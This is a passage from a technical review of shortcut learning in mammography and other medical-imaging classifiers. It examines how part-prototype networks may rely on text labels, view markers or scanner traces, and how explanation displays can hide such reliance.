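Removing the text does not stop a network from recognising where an image came from. Tsue and colleagues removed all markings outside the breast before training the three models in the table above, and the first model still learned to favour British exams. A network they trained to tell the two countries apart had an AUC of 0.954.

Hajishafiezahramini, Hamilton and colleagues (2026), in *Dataset-Origin Signatures and Shortcut Learning in Screening Mammography AI*, used three public mammography collections: a screening programme in Newfoundland and Labrador, a Chinese digital collection and a set of scanned films from the United States. They cropped each image to the breast, blacked out everything else and rescaled the brightness. A simple classifier, using features from a network already trained on mammograms, still identified the source collection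 almost perfectly, with an average AUC of 0.9998. Scanned film has a visible grain, which probably made part of the task easy. But *Understanding Dataset Bias in Medical Imaging* (2025) reports 98.96% accuracy at the same task on chest X-rays with only the heart and lung tissue left.

Some markings also remain after the background is removed because they lie over the breast. Schueppert, Glocker and Roschewitz (2024), in *Radio-opaque artefacts in digital mammography*, labelled 22,012 images by hand for skin markers, implants and similar objects. They trained a detector on these labels and ran it on all 398,458 images of EMBED, a US collection. Triangular skin markers, which show where someone felt a lump, appeared on 1% of images with normal results and 8% of the others. The paddles and frames used for close-up views appeared on 2% of images with normal results and 28% of the others. Using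 only the presence of this close-up equipment to separate the two groups gives an AUC of about 0.63, by the formula for yes-or-no rules.

A model that relies on the triangles repeats what the examiner already knew and may add little for a woman whose lump nobody has felt.

Masking can also discard useful information. In *MedSAM-based lung masking for multi-label chest X-ray classification* (2025), a network trained on unmasked X-rays had the best overall AUC. Masking may have lowered performance by removing useful anatomy or by removing a shortcut. A test set from the same source cannot show which, because either one would raise AUC on that set.

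### Available information and what a model uses

The marker-only model shows that view markers contain information about cancer, but not that a model given the whole image would use it. That model might rely on the tumour instead, or learn to use both. *Counterfactual Analysis of Extent Leakage from Annotation-Derived Prompts* (2026) discusses this limit for partial-input baselines, which are models that receive only part of the normal input. Their score is a lower bound on the information in that part, since a better model might extract more.

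Tsue and colleagues removed the markings before training every full-image model, so their paper does not compare a network trained with view markers to one trained without them.

The Newfoundland study shows how easily a reader can assume that a model used a clue because the clue was available. Hajishafiezahramini and colleagues trained a model to separate normal from suspicious screening exams, then added abnormal cases from the other two collections. The AUC on the Newfoundland test images fell from 0.737 to between 0.620 and 0.644. They argue that the model had shifted towards detecting an image's source instead of disease. All the added images were abnormal, so the source would have been a very good clue.

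Their own results partly conflict with this explanation. They also tested the models on sets that included abnormal images from the added collections, while every normal image came from Newfoundland. A model that relied heavily on source should have scored nearly all the outside images above the normal ones. Unless there were few outside images, this would have raised the AUC sharply, but it was only 0.648 to 0.653. The added cases may have done harm in another way, for example because their tumours were more obvious than those found in screening.

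Altering the input to a trained model is a stronger test of what it relies on, because the model was free to use the whole image during training. Sourget and colleagues took a network trained on full chest X-rays and tested it on images with the lungs removed. Its AUC for effusion was 0.86, compared with 0.47 when it was given only the lungs, cut out along their outline. This suggests that it relied on the surroundings. But effusion often shows at the edge of the lungs, which a tight outline can cut off, and the AUC rose to 0.91 when the researchers kept the whole rectangle around the lungs. The network had also not been trained on images of lungs against a black background, which may have contributed to the 0.47 score.

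Schueppert and colleagues found that their mammography screening model classified images with triangular markers as positive almost regardless of the true result. They did not erase the triangles and rerun the model, so it could have been responding to the breast tissue in those images instead.

Kang, Anzaku and colleagues (2025), in *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers*, avoid the unfamiliar black areas by deleting parts of the image from a vision transformer's input. This type of network cuts an image into small squares, 196 in this case, and can run with some of them missing. They delete one square at a time and record how far the model's confidence in the correct class drops. They then divide the largest drop from a square outside the relevant region by the largest drop from a square inside it. A ratio above 1 means that the most influential square lies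 outside the relevant region.

This method detected models that relied on watermarks in ordinary photographs. In VinDr-Mammo, a public collection of mammograms, it found images in which areas outside the breast, such as fat on the chest wall, influenced the prediction. The paper shows examples of mammograms but does not report a count of such cases, and none of the examples involves a view marker.

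Deleting squares could also miss the shortcut that Tsue and colleagues describe. If a missing marker raises a model's cancer score, deleting the blank square still leaves the marker missing, so the score may hardly change. Adding a marker to the image would be a more direct test.

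## What researchers found when they inspected trained prototypes

A reviewer can inspect a part-prototype network's prototypes directly instead of masking or deleting parts of an image. While developing IAIA-BL, Barnett and colleagues trained an ordinary ProtoPNet on mammograms and inspected its prototypes. Some of the prototypes for spiculated masses (masses with spikes radiating from the edge) showed healthy tissue, even though the network's high validation accuracy had suggested that it had learned medically relevant features. The network was using a resemblance to healthy tissue as evidence that a mass had spikes.

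### Good accuracy from the wrong tissue

The dataset held 1,136 images of breast masses from 484 patients at Duke University Health System. The researchers wanted to classify the edge of each mass, called its margin, because radiologists use it to judge whether a mass is likely to be cancer. They excluded obscured margins and 41 masses of a rarer type, which left 516 images with circumscribed (sharply outlined), indistinct (blurred) or spiculated margins. They tested the models on 78 images.

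Barnett and colleagues introduced activation precision to measure whether the prototypes matched the mass. They enlarge a prototype's activation map to the size of the image, select the top 5% of pixels, and calculate the share that lies in the region a radiologist marked as relevant. A 224-by-224 image has 50,176 pixels, so the top 5% is about 2,509. If 1,280 of those lie in the marked region, the activation precision is 0.51. The researchers calculate this only for prototypes of the image's own class, then average over prototypes and images.

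They report the measure at two scales. At lesion scale, the relevant region is the whole marked lesion. At fine scale, it is only the part of the margin that a radiologist marked as showing the margin type. Neither version requires a prototype to cover the whole region, since a useful prototype may respond to a single spike.

| Model | AUC for margin type | Lesion-scale precision | Fine-scale precision |
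|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 0.911 | 0.51 | 0.24 |
| VGG-16 with Grad-CAM | 0.947 | 0.45 | 0.21 |
| VGG-16 with Grad-CAM++ | 0.947 | 0.53 | 0.24 |
| IAIA-BL | 0.951 | 0.94 | 0.41 |

Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++ are two ways of computing a saliency map for VGG-16, a conventional network. ProtoPNet had a good AUC, but about half of its most activated pixels were outside the lesion.

That score may be little better than chance for large masses. A map that highlighted pixels at random would score the lesion's share of the image, and these images were cropped to each mass and some surrounding tissue. In a preliminary experiment on another dataset, the researchers added a 100-pixel border on each side. With that border, a lesion box 250 pixels wide fills 31% of the crop, and one 500 pixels wide fills 51%.

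### A penalty for matching the wrong place

IAIA-BL keeps ProtoPNet's loss terms in a slightly relaxed form and adds a fine-annotation loss, which uses a radiologist's markings to penalise matches in irrelevant places. A radiologist marked the relevant part of the margin on only 30 images. For the others, the researchers used the box around the lesion. The loss adds up two penalties for each annotated image:

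FineLoss = Σ (same-class prototypes) ‖mask ⊙ enlarged map‖ + Σ (other-class prototypes) ‖map‖

The map is the prototype's activation map. The mask is 0 at every relevant pixel and 1 everywhere else, and ⊙ multiplies the two pixel by pixel. The double bars mean the square root of the sum of the squared values.

Suppose an activation map has four values, with 6 and 2 on the marked margin and 3 and 4 on healthy tissue. If the prototype belongs to the image's class, the mask sets the 6 and the 2 to zero, and the penalty is √(9 + 16) = 5. Training can lower this penalty only by weakening the matches on healthy tissue. If the prototype belongs to another class, no mask applies, so all four values count and the penalty is √65, or about 8.1. This second penalty discourages a "spiculated" prototype from matching any part of a circumscribed mass, even its margin.

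IAIA-BL, which adds the fine-annotation loss to ProtoPNet, raised lesion-scale precision from 0.51 to 0.94 and fine-scale precision from 0.24 to 0.41. The AUC rose from 0.911 to 0.951, but the 95% confidence intervals overlap widely, and IAIA-BL also differs from ProtoPNet in averaging the nine highest similarities. Barnett and colleagues tested the two changes separately in tuning experiments on their validation images. Versions without the fine-annotation loss were among those with the highest AUC, but their activation precision was lower. So the loss probably explains why the prototypes moved onto the lesion, and the averaging probably explains most of the gain in AUC. Comparing the versions by AUC alone would have given a developer no reason to prefer the one that used the lesion.

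A fine-scale precision of 0.41 also means that 59% of the most activated pixels were still outside the marked part of the margin. Yang, Kishore and colleagues (2024) tried to improve on this with *FPN-IAIA-BL*, a successor that compares prototypes with finer grids of up to 56 by 56 cells. Their radiology team found the prototypes for circumscribed and spiculated masses compelling, but those for indistinct margins often activated outside the lesion, even though training included a modified fine-annotation loss. The researchers suggest this is because healthy breast tissue also contains soft boundaries. The average AUC of FPN-IAIA-BL was 0.88, compared with 0.95 for IAIA-BL.

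These studies provide little evidence about text labels, because the crops around each mass probably excluded most of them. They do show that ProtoPNet can learn prototypes from an irrelevant part of a mammogram if nothing in the loss prevents it. On a whole mammogram, the fine-annotation loss should also penalise a prototype for matching a label outside the marked region, but only if the label appears on annotated images.

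### Writing among the prototypes for bone X-rays

Nauta and colleagues found text prototypes, but not in mammograms. They trained PIP-Net on MURA, a public collection of shoulder, arm and hand X-rays labelled "normal" or "abnormal". The model classified 82.1% of the test images correctly and used 75 prototypes with non-zero weights.

Nauta and colleagues displayed the ten prototypes with the highest weights for each class. Most of those for "abnormal" showed metal, such as plates, screws and shoulder prostheses. Most of those for "normal" showed bones and joints, but one showed rotated text, which the researchers describe as a spurious correlation.

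This prototype had a positive weight, so it added to the "normal" score whenever the model detected it. On average, a MURA test image contained only 7.6 prototypes that counted towards either class, so one text prototype could be a substantial part of the evidence. The researchers did not add text to the X-rays or erase it, so nobody knows how many diagnoses the prototype changed. They ran an insertion test only on skin photographs, with a different shortcut.

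In the hip data, Nauta and colleagues found a prototype for text that appeared in the upper-right corner of a few images. PIP-Net learned this prototype in the first training stage, before using any diagnoses. They report no weight for it, so there is no evidence that it influenced a prediction. The prototype was useful as a warning about the data, because the hospital had already removed protected health information from these images. They suggest using such prototypes to check whether anonymisation worked.

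Their ankle model had a prototype that represented casts and splints and counted towards "fracture". Like a doctor's note, a cast shows that someone has already diagnosed or suspected an injury. The researchers had meant to exclude follow-up examinations, where casts are common, but the prototype showed that some had remained in the data.

### Whole mammograms

The most systematic inspection of prototypes in mammography used whole images, which could include text labels. Pathak, Schlötterer and colleagues (2024), in *Prototype-based Interpretable Breast Cancer Prediction Models*, trained ProtoPNet, PIP-Net and BRAIxProtoPNet++. BRAIxProtoPNet++ extends ProtoPNet by also learning from a second network trained on the whole image and by taking every prototype from a different training image. It had no public code, so they rebuilt it.

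The researchers used three public datasets. CBIS-DDSM has 3,103 scanned mammograms from 1,566 patients, CMMD has 5,202 mammograms from 1,775 patients in China, and VinDr-Mammo has 20,000 from 5,000 patients in Vietnam. They resized every image to 1,536 by 768 pixels and do not mention removing labels. Resizing would shrink a 40-pixel-high digit on a 4,000-pixel-high mammogram to about 15 pixels, so a network could probably still pick up the shapes of characters.

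The prototype models were about as accurate as conventional networks. The best prototype model had an AUC of 0.79 on CBIS-DDSM and 0.86 on CMMD, compared with 0.80 and 0.84 for the best conventional network.

Pathak and colleagues then measured the quality of the prototypes on CBIS-DDSM, the only one of the three datasets with detailed labels for each abnormality. For each prototype, they compared the ten best-matching training patches with the regions the dataset marks as abnormal. The values below are averaged over three training runs.

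| Measure | ProtoPNet | BRAIxProtoPNet++ | PIP-Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prototypes with a non-zero weight | 400 | 400 | 90 |
| Relevance: share that match an abnormality | 0.36 | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Purity: share of the ten patches showing the prototype's main type (mass or calcification) | 0.37 | 0.22 | 0.31 |
| Uniqueness: different categories per relevant prototype | 0.13 | 0.31 | 0.53 |
| Coverage: share of the 132 categories represented | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
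| Relevant prototypes weighted towards the right class | 0.52 | 0.61 | 0.65 |
| Overlap of the top prototype with the abnormality | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.07 |
| Overlap of the top ten prototypes | 0.13 | 0.10 | 0.13 |

Calcifications are small deposits of calcium, some of which indicate cancer. The purity and uniqueness values cover only the relevant prototypes. Overlap means intersection over union (IoU), the area shared by the patch and the marked region divided by the total area they cover.

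Only 28% to 36% of the prototypes counted as relevant, even though the criterion was lenient. A prototype counted if just one of its ten patches contained the centre of a marked abnormality. Each patch was 130 by 130 pixels, or 1.4% of the image, so ten patches placed at random in ten images would include at least one centre about 13% of the time. If the patches all fell within the breast, and the breast filled half of each image, the figure would be about 25%. Pathak and colleagues report no such baseline, but by this rough estimate the models did not do much better than random patches of breast.

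The criterion is also too strict for large masses. A patch centred on the edge of a mass 300 pixels wide does not reach the mass's centre, so a prototype of a spiculated edge could count as irrelevant even though a radiologist would consider it highly relevant. The fixed patch size also limits the overlap scores. A patch entirely within a marked box 260 pixels wide has an IoU of only 0.25.

Even the relevant prototypes did not always support the right diagnosis. In ProtoPNet, only 52% of them had their highest weight for the class in which their type of abnormality was more common, close to the roughly 50% expected from guessing between two classes.

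The researchers found prototypes of normal tissue and black background in all three models. ProtoPNet had also learned several near-identical prototypes of the pectoral muscle on CMMD. Some prototypes of edges and background had non-zero weights, so they affected the class scores. In a randomly chosen malignant case from CMMD, ProtoPNet's most activated prototypes included black regions and edges, although one showed the lesion. The top three PIP-Net prototypes for "malignant" all showed the lesion.

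Pathak and colleagues expected some background prototypes and say these should have low weights, because black background usually contributes little to a diagnosis. But a prototype of blank background could encode a missing view marker, which the marker-only model of Tsue and colleagues associated with cancer. Nobody has reported whether any of the black prototypes in these models encoded a missing marker.

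### The search for a text prototype in mammography

As of October 2026, there appears to be no published example of a text prototype in a trained mammography model. Neither the Duke studies nor Pathak and colleagues report one. The closest documented case is the rotated text in MURA.

Few researchers have trained models that could learn a text label or patient ID as a prototype. *Human-aligned Deep Learning* (2025), a thesis that applies ProtoPNet to breast masses, reports that at the time of the study its author knew of only one earlier model, IAIA-BL, that used part-prototypes to classify masses in mammograms as benign or malignant.

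More recent work has not settled the matter. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Prototype Networks for Medical Image Analysis* (2025), from Eindhoven University of Technology, compared prototypes with boxes drawn by physicians, using one dataset of mammograms and one of colorectal polyps. Its abstract reports a mean overlap (IoU) of 0.25 ± 0.29 but does not specify for which dataset, and it concludes that the prototypes correspond visually to clinically relevant regions. If 0.29 is the standard deviation, it is larger than the mean. Since IoU cannot fall below zero, this suggests that many prototypes barely overlapped the boxes while others fitted them well.

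*MedFormer-UR* (2026) describes a newer type of network that retrieves the learned prototypes most similar to each test mammogram. Correctly classified images usually strongly matched a typical benign or malignant prototype, while ambiguous images had weaker or competing matches. But a strong match does not establish that a prototype shows anatomy, because a new mammogram containing a text label would also strongly match a prototype that shows the same label.

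*Mammo-SAE* inspected a model without prototypes. It used a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites a model's internal features as a longer list in which only a few are active at once. Of the ten features most associated with suspicious calcifications, seven responded strongly within the marked area. Another responded to background, whether or not the image showed a suspicious calcification. The paper takes this as evidence that the model relies partly on irrelevant features. That is possible, but a feature active in both classes may do little to separate them, and the experiments did not isolate its effect because they switched features off in groups. The paper does not mention any feature that responds to text.

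The lack of a documented case is only weak evidence that mammography models do not learn text prototypes. Barnett and colleagues and Yang and colleagues used cropped images. Pathak and colleagues used whole images, but their framework treats a label like any other region outside the abnormality. About 256 of ProtoPNet's 400 prototypes did not count as relevant, and they did not report how many of these showed muscle, background or anything else. For their figures, they chose eight "reasonable looking" prototypes per model, so a few text prototypes could have been among the rest.

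### What a reviewer can miss

Pathak et al. and Nauta et al. both displayed the ten best-matching patches for a prototype. Ten images are about 0.4% of the 2,458 in the CBIS-DDSM training set. A prototype could match ten masses very closely and a printed label slightly less closely in hundreds of other images. The reviewer would then see only masses, even though the label would still add to the score.

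Looking at a random sample of each prototype's matches would help, but it takes a lot of work. Suppose 5% of a prototype's matches are text. A reviewer who looked at ten random patches would miss the text 60% of the time, and would need to look at 59 for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. For a model with 400 prototypes, that comes to 23,600 patches.

The framework of Pathak and colleagues would count a prototype as relevant if it matched a lesion in one of its top ten patches and printed text in the other nine. This concern is more than theoretical, because some trained prototypes do match a mix of features. In their models, one ProtoPNet prototype matched spiculated masses in some images and normal tissue in others, and one PIP-Net prototype matched both masses and calcifications. Nauta and colleagues found that longer training left PIP-Net with fewer prototypes, which shortens explanations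 but leaves fewer prototypes to represent different features.

Average scores can also hide a bad prototype. IAIA-BL's 11 prototypes have an average lesion-scale precision of 0.94, but ten perfect prototypes and one with a precision of 0.34 would give the same average. A reviewer looking for a text prototype needs each prototype's score. Activation precision also leaves out images of other classes, so it cannot detect a "spiculated" prototype that matches a text label on images of circumscribed masses.

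Developers also have to inspect a model's prototypes again each time they retrain it, because a clean inspection of one model is weak evidence about the next, even when both are trained with the same code. Over three runs that differed only in their random starting values, ProtoPNet's relevance score had a mean of 0.36 and a standard deviation of 0.23, and PIP-Net's number of prototypes had a mean of 90 and a standard deviation of 83.

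Finally, reviewers may see a medical reason where there is none. In the hip model of Nauta and colleagues, one of the two most heavily weighted fracture prototypes was at the joint where the thigh bone meets its socket, although the fracture was often slightly lower. The researchers suggest that the network may have detected arthritis or bone degeneration, which, like hip fracture, becomes more common with age. They also acknowledge that the prototype may be a shortcut. A reviewer cannot tell from the patch which explanation is right, and one who expects the model to use anatomy may accept the first plausible explanation.

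Pathak and colleagues propose that clinicians study each prototype before a model goes into use, agree on a name and description for it, and correct the names and descriptions during everyday work. They had not yet tested this with clinicians. Printed letters should be hard to mistake for anatomy, so a text prototype is one of the easier faults to name correctly, as long as the displayed patches include the letters.

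## Tests of whether the displayed patch drives the prediction

When a network relies on writing, its prototype explanation can fail visibly or in a hidden way. In a visible failure, the displayed patch shows the printed label, so a radiologist can tell that something is wrong. In a hidden failure, the patch shows breast tissue, but the score depends on a label elsewhere in the image or on traces left by the scanner or the file format. The explanation looks medically sound, so the radiologist has no reason to question it.

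The rotated text in the bone X-ray model was a failure that reviewers could see by inspecting prototypes. To find failures that inspection cannot reveal, they have to alter the image and measure how the score changes.

### How distant pixels affect a match

ProtoPNet chooses the patch to display by enlarging the activation map to the size of the image. This treats each grid cell as if it described only its own square of pixels, but a much larger set of pixels, the cell's receptive field, can affect its value.

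The receptive field grows because each filter combines a cell with its neighbours. On a 7-by-7 grid, neighbouring cells are 32 pixels apart, so a 3-by-3 filter extends the field by 32 pixels in every direction. Three such filters in a row widen it by 192 pixels, on top of the widening from earlier layers. Xu-Darme, Quénot and colleagues (2023), in *Sanity checks for patch visualisation in prototype-based image classification*, point out that a cell's value may depend on the entire image. They also note that ProtoPNet's code calculates the receptive field but never uses it.

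A cell over a tumour could therefore contain information about a label some distance away. If the label is common on cancer images, training could produce a prototype that matches a tumour strongly only when the label is nearby. The best match would still be at the tumour, so the displayed patch would show the tumour. Prototype projection would not expose the problem, because it copies the whole cell vector, including whatever the label contributed.

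In larger images, such as the whole mammograms that Pathak and colleagues used, a label is less likely to affect cells that show breast tissue. If a cell's receptive field is 500 pixels wide, a label more than 250 pixels from the field's centre cannot affect that cell. However, view markers should be placed near the armpit, so they may fall inside the receptive fields of cells that show breast tissue. Vision transformers have no such distance limit, because each image square can receive information from all the others.

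### Compression traces in bird photographs

In *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) planted a clue that people can barely see. They used the photographs of 200 bird species on which Chen and colleagues had tested ProtoPNet. They applied heavy JPEG compression, which discards detail and leaves faint traces, to the photographs of 100 species chosen at random. They left the other photographs unchanged, creating a mix like one that might result from collecting images from two sources. They then trained ProtoPNets built on three standard networks.

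The last column below gives the results after they retrained the networks with a 50% chance of compressing any training image, whatever its species.

| Network | Test images compressed as in training | Uncompressed test images | Uncompressed, after random compression in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 80.2% | 44.8% | 76.3% |
| ResNet-34 | 82.1% | 46.1% | 77.7% |
| VGG-19 | 81.1% | 49.6% | 76.3% |

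The first two columns use identical photographs for the 100 unchanged species, so the whole drop comes from the other 100. If the two halves are about the same size, accuracy on the species with compressed training images fell by roughly 63 to 72 percentage points.

The explanations did not sensibly account for this. On a compressed photograph, the network matched a prototype to a part of the bird that a person would also find similar. On the uncompressed version, the similarity dropped sharply, although the two versions look almost the same. The patch could be in exactly the right place without making the clue visible, because the clue was the compression traces inside it.

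Something similar could happen in mammography. Tsue and colleagues' cancer model favoured British exams even after they removed the markings outside the breast. In a part-prototype network, a prototype taken from a British exam might show ordinary tissue but match other images based on how British equipment processes them.

Random compression during training reduced the gap between the two test sets to less than two points. It lowered accuracy on uncompressed photographs only slightly, by at most 1.9 points compared with ProtoPNets trained without compression. Hoffmann and colleagues still saw some changes in which prototypes matched best, so the problem was not fully solved. They also knew which clue to randomise, which a developer with mammograms from several hospitals may not know.

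In a second experiment, they added noise to photographs, too faint for a person to notice, and made the network match a prototype of a bird's head to the stomach of the bird in the photograph. They tried this on 200 correctly classified photographs and counted a success if at least one of the five strongest matches moved to the chosen place. They succeeded on 99.5% with ResNet-18 and 93.0% with ResNet-34. Training the networks to resist such noise cut these rates to 34.0% and 27.0%, but also lowered accuracy by about 20 percentage points. This kind of noise doesn't occur by accident, so the compression experiment is more relevant to mammography.

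*This looks like what?* (2025), a review of part-prototype models, describes the meaning of a match as still unclear. A high similarity score might reflect colour, shape or neither, even if the display puts the patch in the right place.

### A yellow square on stop signs

A coloured square is a closer stand-in for a printed label because it is small and easy to see. *This looks more like that* (2021) describes a ProtoPNet trained on five classes of traffic sign, with a yellow square added to every training image of a stop sign. Ideally, the network would have represented the square with its own prototype, which a reviewer could have spotted. The results indicate that the remaining stop-sign prototypes also contained information about the square.

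This is the most direct evidence here that a hidden failure can involve a visible marking, so deleting the prototype that shows a marking may not remove the marking's influence. However, the square appeared in all the stop-sign images, and text labels on mammograms rarely separate the classes that cleanly.

### Altering pixels outside the patch

Sacha, Jura and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations*, measured how strongly a match depends on pixels that the user does not see. For each test photograph of a bird, they took the most activated prototype and drew a box around the top 10% of its activation values. They then used a 40-step search to alter only the pixels outside the box and weaken the match as much as possible. If the match depended only on the pixels inside the box, the prototype's activation would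 stay the same.

Although nothing inside the box had changed, ProtoPNet's average activation fell by 23.7%, and about 13 more prototypes from other classes overtook the original one. Accuracy fell from 76.4% to 68.2%.

Sacha and colleagues tried two remedies, an alignment loss and masking augmentation. For the alignment loss, the network processes each training image twice, the second time with everything outside the prototype's most activated area masked, and the loss penalises any difference between the two activation maps. Masking augmentation covers random rectangles in half of the training images with grey or noise. The table compares ordinary training with the best variant for each model. TesNet, ProtoPool and ProtoTree are relatives of ProtoPNet.

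| Model | Fall in activation, ordinary training | Fall in activation, best variant | Accuracy on altered images, ordinary training | Accuracy on altered images, best variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 23.7% | 1.7% | 68.2% | 74.0% |
| TesNet | 3.4% | 0.1% | 75.8% | 81.5% |
| ProtoPool | 11.2% | 8.4% | 76.0% | 77.4% |
| ProtoTree | 6.5% | 1.7% | 70.4% | 78.0% |

A small drop in activation can accompany a large drop in accuracy. In the ordinarily trained ProtoTree, activation fell by only 6.5%, but accuracy fell by 12.1 points, a larger drop than ProtoPNet's.

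A remedy may also work on one dataset and fail on another. Masking augmentation alone reduced the drop in ProtoPNet's activation from 23.7% to 5.0% on birds, but left it at about 28% on photographs of cars. Adding the alignment loss reduced the drop on cars to 1.3%. The alignment loss lengthens training by about 40% on average.

On a mammogram, the alignment loss should discourage a prototype from showing a tumour while depending on a label outside the activated area. It would not stop a prototype from matching the label itself, because the label would then be inside the unmasked area. The loss could therefore make reliance on a label visible in the displayed patch, where a reviewer has a better chance of catching it.

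The 23.7% figure comes from a search for the most damaging changes, so it does not estimate the effect of a real text label, which is not designed to disrupt a match. However, a network can learn to use a label that is more common on cancer images, whereas the bird networks had nothing to learn from those changes.

### Patches that make a sound model look faulty

An imprecise patch can also cause a false alarm. Xu-Darme and colleagues tested whether the match depended on the pixels that a map marked as most important. They blackened these pixels in steps, up to 2% of the image, and averaged the share of the original similarity that remained at each step. The closer the average is to 1, the less the match depended on those pixels.

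For ProtoTree's bird prototypes, the enlarged activation map scored 0.98 and a random map scored 0.99, so the enlarged map was almost useless as a guide to the pixels behind a match. *This looks more like that* introduced prototypical relevance propagation (PRP), which traces a similarity score back through the network's layers to the pixels. PRP scored 0.78.

ProtoPNet did better, partly because the researchers cropped its photographs to the bird. With ResNet-50, the enlarged map scored 0.39, PRP 0.31 and the random map 0.77.

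They then counted how many patches appeared to show background, meaning that less than 5% of the highlighted area overlapped the bird. With enlarged maps, 35.4% of ProtoTree's prototypes and 51.9% of the matching patches in test images seemed to show background. With PRP, only one prototype (0.5%) and 0.5% of the matching patches did. Most of the apparent reliance on background came from errors in drawing the patches. In *Sanity checks and improvements for patch visualisation in prototype-based image classification*, a longer version of the paper, Xu-Darme, Quénot and colleagues (2023) warn that the same imprecision can hide a real shortcut, such as a watermark.

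The match itself often depended on a small area. For ProtoPNet with ResNet-50, blackening less than 2% of the image, chosen by PRP, removed more than 80% of the average similarity between a prototype and its source image. That is about 1,000 pixels, roughly the area of one grid cell. With VGG-19, the same reduction required blackening around 7% of the image. A large receptive field therefore lets distant pixels affect a match, but not necessarily all equally.

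These results make the mammography findings in the previous section harder to interpret. ProtoPNet selects its patches using enlarged activation maps, so some of the black background prototypes that Pathak and colleagues found may respond to nearby breast tissue. Likewise, some prototypes displayed as tissue may respond to something else.

Barnett and colleagues also used enlarged maps to calculate activation precision. IAIA-BL's high score shows that the highlighted area was mostly on the lesion, but pixels outside the lesion could still have affected the prediction. The fine-annotation loss acts directly on the activation map, so it can move the highlighted area without stopping the model from using information from elsewhere in the image.

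### Changing the display or the network

PRP improves the display of an existing model, so a developer can use it without retraining. *Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks* (2023) proposes a different network that locates each prototype by its receptive field instead of enlarging the activation map. An accurate patch is too large to explain much if the receptive field covers most of the image, but making the field too small may reduce the network's accuracy.

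*Keeping Parts Honest* (2026) evaluates a vision transformer that divides its prediction among separate parts of the image. On 200 test images, the researchers removed each part and compared the effect with the contribution the explanation had assigned to it. The rank correlation, which is 1 when two lists have the same order, was 0.94. No competing method scored above 0.34.

The paper also notes that contributions adding up exactly to the score prove little, because this is true of any weighted sum. In the earlier worked example, the contributions would still add up exactly to the malignant score if the displayed patch had nothing to do with the text prototype's points.

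### Evidence from medical images

The figures from Hoffmann, Sacha, Xu-Darme and their colleagues come from images of birds and cars, and the yellow square comes from traffic signs. These tests show that the display can mislead, but their percentages may not apply to mammograms, which differ in size, contrast and the amount of empty background. Hoffmann and colleagues expected the problem to be more serious in medical imaging, because people notice a nonsensical explanation of a bird more easily than one of a scan.

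Medical evaluations have often measured where a patch falls. None of Pathak and colleagues' measures involves removing a patch, or altering the rest of the mammogram, to see whether the score changes.

*GRAPE* (2026), a prototype system for medical images, had pointing scores of only 7% to 14%. A pointing score is usually the share of cases in which the highest point of a map falls inside the region an expert marked. The paper attributes the low scores to its coarse 7-by-7 maps. That is plausible, but a network that relied on the wrong part of the image could score just as low, so a measure of location alone cannot show which explanation is right.

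### Saliency maps and clues that nobody announced

Saliency maps face a related problem. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues planted shortcuts in hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs, then trained conventional networks on them. The shortcuts were a hospital tag reading "MGH", a pattern of stripes and a blurred background. Each appeared in only one class, such as hand X-rays of children before puberty.

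An insertion test checked whether a network relied on the planted clue. It added the clue to images that the network had assigned to other classes and measured the percentage that moved to the clue's class. Networks above 85% counted as reliant. Normal networks had to stay below 10% for every clue.

The researchers then tested four types of saliency map. When a hand X-ray contained the tag, the reliant network's maps highlighted it. Their similarity to an ideal map marking only the tag ranged from 0.65 to 0.81, where 1 means identical. But maps from the normal network, which ignored the tag, still scored between 0.46 and 0.61. A highlighted label is therefore weak evidence that a network uses it.

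They also tested TCAV, which measures how sensitive a class score is to a concept the user defines with example images. TCAV detected the tag and the stripes only when the researchers tested for those concepts. A third approach ranks training images by their influence on a prediction. It returned more marked training images when someone chose a marked test image. Neither the saliency maps nor TCAV reliably revealed the blur, even when the researchers knew about it.

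Adebayo and colleagues simulated a user who does not know about the clue by comparing reliant and normal networks' explanations of unmarked images. They concluded that none of the methods reliably exposed the problem. For three of the four saliency methods, however, the two networks' maps of hand X-rays had a similarity of only 0.35 to 0.39, which is weak on the researchers' own scale. The maps differed, but a developer with only one network could not make this comparison. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues more optimistically that some of these methods may help to detect unknown clues.

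Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend using a dog-breed classifier. Participants answered on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). Only some of them knew that the classifier might rely on a planted clue. The table gives the median ratings.

| Explanation | Reliant network, not warned | Reliant network, warned | Normal network, not warned | Normal network, warned |
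|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Saliency map (SmoothGrad) | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| TCAV | 3 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Explanations made people who had no warning less confident in the reliant network, lowering its median rating from 4 to 3, but did not lead them to reject it. Only people who had a warning and saw TCAV results gave it a median rating below the midpoint. People who saw influential training images gave both networks the same rating.

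The study did not include part-prototype networks, whose prototypes a reviewer can check one by one. But that reviewer is in much the same position as the participants who had no warning when a failure is hidden. Developers of mammography models already know to suspect printed labels and can test their effect by adding or erasing them, but traces of a scanner or a compression setting are harder to anticipate.

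## Experiments in removing unwanted prototypes

Once a reviewer has found a text prototype, the developer has to remove it without damaging the rest of the model. Rudin and colleagues warned that deleting it can bias the model towards classes with more prototypes left. Replacing it with a medically relevant one would keep the number of prototypes per class equal, but they left open how to do this systematically without lowering accuracy or retraining the model from scratch.

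Suppose a network has five malignant and five benign prototypes, each with a weight of 1 for its own class and 0 for the other. A borderline mammogram has a similarity of 0.7 to every prototype, so both classes score 3.5 and the probability of malignancy is 0.5. If the developer deletes two malignant prototypes that show text, the malignant score drops to 2.1 and the probability to 0.20. The deleted 1.4 points came from text rather than breast tissue, but training had fitted the other weights to a score that included them. Refitting the last-layer weights can compensate and is much quicker than training the whole network, but it uses the same training images, which still contain the text.

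### Switching prototypes off

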